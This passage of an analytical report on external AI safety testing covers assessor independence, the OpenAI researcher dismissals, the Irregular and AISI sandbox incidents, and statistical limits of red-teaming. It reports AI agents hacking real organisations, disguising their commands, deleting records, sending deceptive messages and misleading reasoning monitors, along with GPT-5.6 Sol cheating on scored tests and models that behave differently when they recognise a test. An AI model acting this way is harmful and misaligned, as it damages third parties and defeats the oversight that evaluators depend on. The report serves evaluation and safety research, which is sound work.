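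Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expects this to get worse. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were short even by that standard. A team can run its existing tests in four days, but if it sees something strange on the third day, it will hardly have time to design a new test and find out why.

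### Who pays, and who needs whom?

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both. Some decline, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors who hope for another contract still have a reason to do so.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. But it does use their unreleased models and free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Refusing payment therefore only partly protects its independence, because a donor can replace OpenAI's money but can't provide access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

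Some reviewers have other business with the company whose products they review. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

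The independence of Goodfire, which analyses the insides of AI models, is less clear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. However, its assessment is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

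Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so a rule that excluded everyone with a connection would leave few competent reviewers. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

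An ordinary company can do some of this at little cost. The airline could pay the security firm's whole fee before the firm delivers its findings, and have the firm report to the board instead of the product manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

### What can reviewers publish?

OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Excerpts from its contracts define confidential information broadly, and one definition includes the assessor's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract.

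One contract excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication. Another lets researchers publish non-commercial work without that approval if their results come from a publicly available version. A researcher under the second contract who found a flaw in an early version could wait for the launch and try to reproduce it. But if OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then, she would still need permission to disclose it.

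The few published accounts of this process don't suggest that OpenAI suppresses bad conclusions. METR (2025) made one material change to its review of the gpt-oss work after OpenAI had read it. The review had compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to discuss how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the comparison but left its conclusions as they were. Readers lost a small piece of evidence about whether OpenAI had listened to METR.

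Much more was missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible because a competitor would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research.

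METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one. Deeper access can therefore make a reviewer's conclusions better informed but harder for the public to verify.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR.

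*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's staff also answered questions and collected more data on request.

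The investigators originally had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time improved the report. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI also supplied a more complete set of transcripts for that visit because the investigators had pointed out gaps in the earlier data.

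OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The team was not asked to examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or earlier incidents during training. The team could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or would prevent another attack.

Even within those limits, three people couldn't read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The records were also imperfect, because in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

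METR says it took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

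OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their substantive findings. Few reviewers admit this kind of influence, and the admission suggests that readers should put more weight on the report's facts than on its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

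METR has since called for broader investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and promised them "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but less clearly so for a finding about how managers make decisions.

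#### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). On 8 October, the three gave their own accounts on X and published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

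Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

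Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

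No public evidence settles the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its investigation and the former employees are describing private conversations. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have regarded something Korbak told METR as a leak while he regarded it as part of his job. A written rule about what employees may tell assessors would make such a disagreement less likely.

The three also said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders nothing.

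#### The November pilots

OpenAI did not end its work with METR, although Korbak and Balesni had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of the four assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

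Critics quickly pointed out that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, on the limits to what assessors can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more to OpenAI's control over the work. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

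| Issue | OpenAI's terms | The critics' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The 2025 terms offered deeper access when an evaluation needed it. The 2026 pilots can include source code, training data and monitoring records. | Von Arx says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none can read employees' messages on Slack. |
| Staff | Assessors in the pilots can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't already approved. | Von Arx says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. |
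| Selection | OpenAI approves the people whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. | Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves each team member in many cases. |
| Publication | In 2025, OpenAI reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy. Under Apollo's 2026 terms, it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. | Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of its subject. |
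| Payment | OpenAI offered to compensate all assessors in 2025. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. | Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. |

The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible assessors, but he thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from what Altman said.

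The limits on talking to staff are probably the most serious. An assessor can ask only for documents she has reason to think exist, and she would often learn that a document exists through casual conversation with staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI therefore can't take it to Apollo in confidence.

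Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo may never be able to publish a true account if the only proof is in a file it can't open.

Assessors can disclose some of these restrictions. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI would lose some public trust if it refused unreasonably. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

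But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. No customer or outside researcher can test those models, so the public will depend on the committee to act on whatever Transluce finds. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

A researcher who tests a public product without an invitation needs nobody's approval to publish, because she hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement. However, she usually has to accept the product's terms of use, which may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. The company could close her account during her research or threaten to sue her.

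A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established good practice.

They also warn against leaving a "liability gap", where someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay for it. Suppose a researcher shows that the airline's chatbot will cancel any booking, and accidentally cancels a stranger's booking. It would make sense to stop the airline from suing her for getting past its filter, but the stranger should still be able to claim the cost of a new ticket from somebody.

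Companies' promises are easier to obtain than a law, but each binds only the company that makes it. If the airline promises not to sue, the developer of its rented model could still close the researcher's account. A law could cover every company at once, though it would have to separate researchers from fraudsters who, when caught, claim they were doing research. The test could be whether the person used fictional bookings, stopped once she had shown the flaw, and reported it promptly.

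Companies have mostly adopted narrower protections through their bug bounties. When OpenAI opened its public bounty in 2023, it offered a safe harbour to security researchers who followed the rules, but it excluded jailbreaks. Bounties that exclude misinformation may likewise give no legal protection to someone who shows that the airline's chatbot misleads passengers about refunds.

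## Can external testing itself cause harm?

A researcher who accidentally cancels a stranger's booking while testing an airline's chatbot harms one traveller. In 2026, tests by Irregular, an outside firm that measures how well unreleased models can hack, did more damage. During these tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the computer systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

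### What happened at Irregular

Irregular is an Israeli company with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express. In a typical test, its staff tell a model to attack a target inside a sandbox (a set of computers isolated from everything else) and score how well the model does.

In these tests, a configuration error left the sandbox connected to the internet, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed. In one test, Irregular's engineers had also invented a company whose name matched a real website, and some models attacked that site.

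The dates below come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside system. Nobody notices until August. |
| April | The earliest of three more incidents with Claude models takes place. |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems. |
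| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records, stops its hacking tests and finds the three incidents that began in April. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations, but gets through to only two of them. |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings. |
| August | OpenAI publishes its account on the 4th. Meta has also disclosed a case by the time Irregular publishes its own findings. |
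| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident. |
| By 19 September | Google confirms its case, about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. |

The fault lasted, or kept recurring, for at least three months. Anthropic discovered it before Irregular did, and only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look. The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, concluded in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

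The developers haven't named the victims. Anthropic considered the worst case to be the one involving the company with the matching name, where Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure. OpenAI's model broke into a real website, but Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta has said little except that its case resembled the others.

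The disclosures add up to about nine organisations: four for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. But models from several developers attacked the site with the matching name, so this total may include the same victim more than once.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs involved attacks on the same company. All three incidents arose in Irregular's test environment or while a model was interacting with it.

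Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. It instead used AI agents to search all 141,006, but the search left out another set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, and found the January incident in the missing set. That incident also happened in a test that Irregular had built.

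Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

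In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. By September, it thought the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Irregular doesn't think the case with the matching name shows anything notable about a particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. But the weak protection doesn't explain why the models tried to break in. Their poor judgement contributed, and so did the open connection, since a properly isolated sandbox would have contained even a reckless model.

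The January incident suggests that testers could also reduce the risk of harm by giving models a way to end a test. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It couldn't, so it kept looking for ways to finish and got into somebody else's system.

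### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed that this one matched a real website because the site wasn't widely known.

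Irregular says that such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitoring is of limited help because it flags attacks, and a hacking test consists largely of attacks. A useful monitor would have to distinguish attacks on the fictional company from attacks on a real one.

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It is also having people check more of the models' actions and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup with the customer and to recheck its test environments, including invented names, before every run.

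In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, because the first known incident had gone unnoticed for months. Irregular usually has to return results within 48 to 72 hours, so developers who leave outside testing until just before a launch may be partly responsible.

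Critics objected most to what Irregular left out. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company gave no total number of incidents and used words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also complained that outsiders couldn't check any of Irregular's claims.

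The claim about a "single scenario" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular may have meant only the case with the matching name. If the fault was confined to one scenario, removing that scenario would fix it. But if several scenarios shared the same network settings, Irregular would need to check every test that used them.

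Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's case came out only in September. The Record says the post didn't mention whether Irregular had notified the affected third parties, but this criticism seems unfair because the version on Irregular's website says they were notified.

### Two incidents with different causes

The July attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own testing, so it isn't an example of harm from an outside tester. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's machines were already online. To test the models' hacking abilities, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in released products.

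AISI had an incident of its own the same month, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. However, some of the models' deceptive messages did go to real people.

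About one in 12 AISI runs went wrong. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because every AISI run had internet access and most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs presumably didn't. AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular did. One advantage was that AISI knew its machines were online. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. It notified OpenAI on 3 August and published a report the next day. AISI also worked with GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted, as described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

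AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them.

AISI and Lahav argue that some hacking tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. They may be right, but the people who could be harmed have no say in the decision, so testers should have to show that a particular test needs this access. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, login credentials that testers can revoke quickly, and emergency shutdown procedures that they have already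 tried.

### Keeping records of test environments

An AI asset inventory usually covers the systems an organisation has deployed. It should also cover the environments where testers run copies of those systems, because a test copy has its own tools, permissions and connections.

Suppose a security firm tests copies of the airline's refund agent with fictional passengers. The copies are supposed to send their emails to a dummy mailbox, but three months later the firm discovers that some could send real emails. The airline has to find out whether any real person received a false promise of a refund. If the firm didn't record which settings each run used, somebody will have to search all the logs and, like Anthropic, may miss some cases.

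A commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Information | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Run and date | Run 212, on 14 September |
| Test environment | The seventh version of the copied refund agent |
| Network access | Could reach the test network but not the internet, according to a check just before the run |
| Permitted targets | The dummy mailbox, the fictional bookings and a payment service with no real money |
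| Model and safeguards | The version the airline adopted in March, with the email filter switched off |
| Shared equipment | The firm also used these machines for two other clients |
| Evidence | The reference number of the full log |

The entry for network access should record what the testers measured. If Irregular had copied this entry from its plans, the record would have shown no internet access for runs that had it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

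### What to put in the contract

The SC Media commentary proposes making these records a condition of the testing contract. Most contracts require the testing firm to notify a client only if something goes wrong in that client's own test. The commentary would also require the firm to tell the airline about a serious fault in any environment that the airline's tests had used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. The notice would list the affected runs, their dates, the control that failed, any contact with outside networks, and the evidence that the firm had and hadn't examined.

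Another term would let the airline ask the firm to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. A large AI developer can often get this help without a special clause, but a smaller client such as the airline might not. The firm could answer without revealing anything about its other clients. It would need its records of those runs, so the contract should also say how long to keep them.

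These terms mainly protect the client, so the contract should also specify who will contact an outsider whose system a test has reached, how soon, and who will pay for any damage. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes. A contract between the airline and its testers couldn't take away a victim's right to sue, but it could prevent a delay while each company waits for the other to contact the victim.

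Anthropic now has requirements for outside partners who run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, which they must meet before they start. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

### Distress, leaks and early access

#### Distress to testers

External testing can also harm the testers, who may spend hours trying to get a model to produce depictions of abuse or sexual violence and then reading or watching the results. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with the work of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies and can suffer lasting psychological harm. Ahmad and colleagues suggest informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

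Testers need to know what material to expect before they accept the work, and they should be able to refuse a subject without losing the job. Otherwise their consent doesn't mean much. Even the airline's mild-looking tests can be upsetting, and a tester who has recently lost a parent shouldn't have to spend a day playing a bereaved passenger. Once a tester has found a harmful response, software can generate and score most of the variations, so fewer people have to read them.

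#### Leaks of dangerous findings

A testing firm's files may contain working jailbreaks, unpublished results and login details for unreleased models, all useful to an attacker. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and invested more in security.

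A company can limit the damage from a leak by giving each tester only the access needed for the task and cancelling it when the work ends. Testers can store the most dangerous findings separately and delete copies they no longer need. But they should keep the records of their test runs, which they may need later to trace a fault.

Publishing findings can also cause harm. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its July incidents to protect the affected organisations. It released the one in which Mythos 5 published harmful software because it wanted others to be able to build on its analysis. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes Anthropic's conclusions about the other incidents harder to check.

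#### Advantage from early access

Early access to AI models can give outside testers an unfair lead over their competitors. A security company that knows in advance what the next model can do could design its own products sooner than its rivals. Investors value this access. When the investment firm Sequoia Capital backed Irregular, it advertised the company's "unprecedented access" to AI developers. No public account suggests that Irregular misused this access.

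Developers can require testers to use what they learn only for the test and to disclose any related business. They can also invite a wider range of testers and publish the less dangerous findings at launch, which shortens the head start testers get from early access. The airline has a similar problem if its security firm also advises a rival airline. It could ask the firm to assign different people to each client, but a team of three or four specialists may be too small to divide.

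## What does a clean external review fail to show?

Suppose the security firm tests the airline's chatbot and reports no flaws. This is some evidence that the chatbot isn't badly broken, because a badly broken one would probably have failed at least once. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate attempts the firm made and how closely they resembled what passengers and fraudsters will do. The report covers only the assets the airline sent for testing, and any estimate of the flaws still undiscovered is rough.

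### What 3,000 clean attempts can show

Imagine that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a false refund promise, and the chatbot never gives one. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would pass each attempt with a probability of 99.9%. The chance of passing all 3,000 would be:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean attempts, gives almost the same limit.

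With a failure rate of up to 0.1%, a popular chatbot with 10 million uses a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day. To lower that limit to 10 failures a day, testers would need about 3 million clean attempts. The airline's refund agent deals with only about 900 passengers a week, so 3,000 clean attempts would mean at most about one failure a week on average. The true number could be zero in both cases, since these figures are upper limits.

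Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean tests are good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. The table applies Kaur's formula to 520 prompts with no failures, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Each row assumes that the two failure rates were equally likely before the test.

| Worse rate | Better rate | Probability of the worse rate after 520 clean prompts |
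| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% |

In the last row, the test barely changes the odds. Larger tests help, but if the worse rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts won't halve the odds that it is the true rate. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

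In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues point out that a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send deployed models billions a day. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to learn more from small tests by measuring each prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether it did. That probability was often tiny but not zero. They then projected how high it would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

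The forecasting method was tested with prompts about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method also assumes that prompts in real use come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt.

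### When even the 0.1% limit fails

The limit is valid only if the 3,000 attempts are independent, and they rarely are, because testers often write variations on a smaller number of ideas. If the firm wrote 25 versions of each of 120 requests, and versions of the same request tended to succeed or fail together even slightly, the 3,000 attempts might be equivalent to only about 880 independent ones. The limit would then rise to about 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day for the popular chatbot. Kaur describes this kind of adjustment as a rough approximation.

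Attackers who adapt cause a bigger problem. A fraudster who gets one forged receipt past the refund agent will send more like it, perhaps 500, and nearly all of them may work. The agent's failure rate then depends on what the fraudster has learned, so the airline can't predict it from the share of the firm's attempts that succeeded.

Good testers adapt too, so if a tester sends 100 messages and bases each one on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt. Suppose 10 equally skilled testers each spend a day attacking the refund agent and all fail. By the same calculation as before, the next such attacker could still have a 26% chance of success.

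However, one failed campaign can be much stronger evidence than one failed prompt. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

A company therefore needs to know how often its testers find flaws that are really there. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and reports that almost no developers publish the result of such a check. The airline could similarly leave a known flaw in one test copy of the chatbot. If the firm misses it, the airline should put less trust in the rest of the report.

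The limit also doesn't apply to real use if the test prompts aren't representative of it. If all 3,000 attempts concerned cancelled flights, the chatbot could still give a wrong answer to every passenger who asks about lost luggage. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. However, attack prompts don't have to look like ordinary messages, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

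### The product changes after the test

Deployed AI systems change often, so Ahmad and colleagues warn that an earlier red teaming exercise may describe risks that no longer exist or underestimate current ones. The airline's rules for retesting its refund agent are meant to catch such changes.

A product can also become less safe without changing. Majumdar and colleagues point out that threats and users' behaviour keep changing after a red team leaves. In 2025, attacks that AISI had developed against OpenAI's o3 model also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Likewise, an attack published for one chatbot may work on the airline's, even if the airline's testers found nothing a week earlier.

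### Testers may not draw out a model's full ability

When a model fails at a dangerous task, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Jones and colleagues found that prompts that usually produced refusals could produce useful instructions when sent enough times. A tester who sent each prompt once would probably have recorded only refusals. Limited access makes this worse. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer of its risks.

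#### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could do long software tasks. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

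GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
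| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, because the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest would mean GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

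None of the treatments is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work.

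METR said it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements would have been. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have seen a precise and fairly reassuring number without knowing how much it depended on the scoring.

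### Models that recognise a test

Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release about an international scientific assessment. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Apollo Research later had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra.

More tests of the same kind don't help if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In that case, 3,000 clean attempts mostly show that the model can recognise tests. Kaur shows mathematically that a single decision to behave well during tests limits how much any number of results can reveal.

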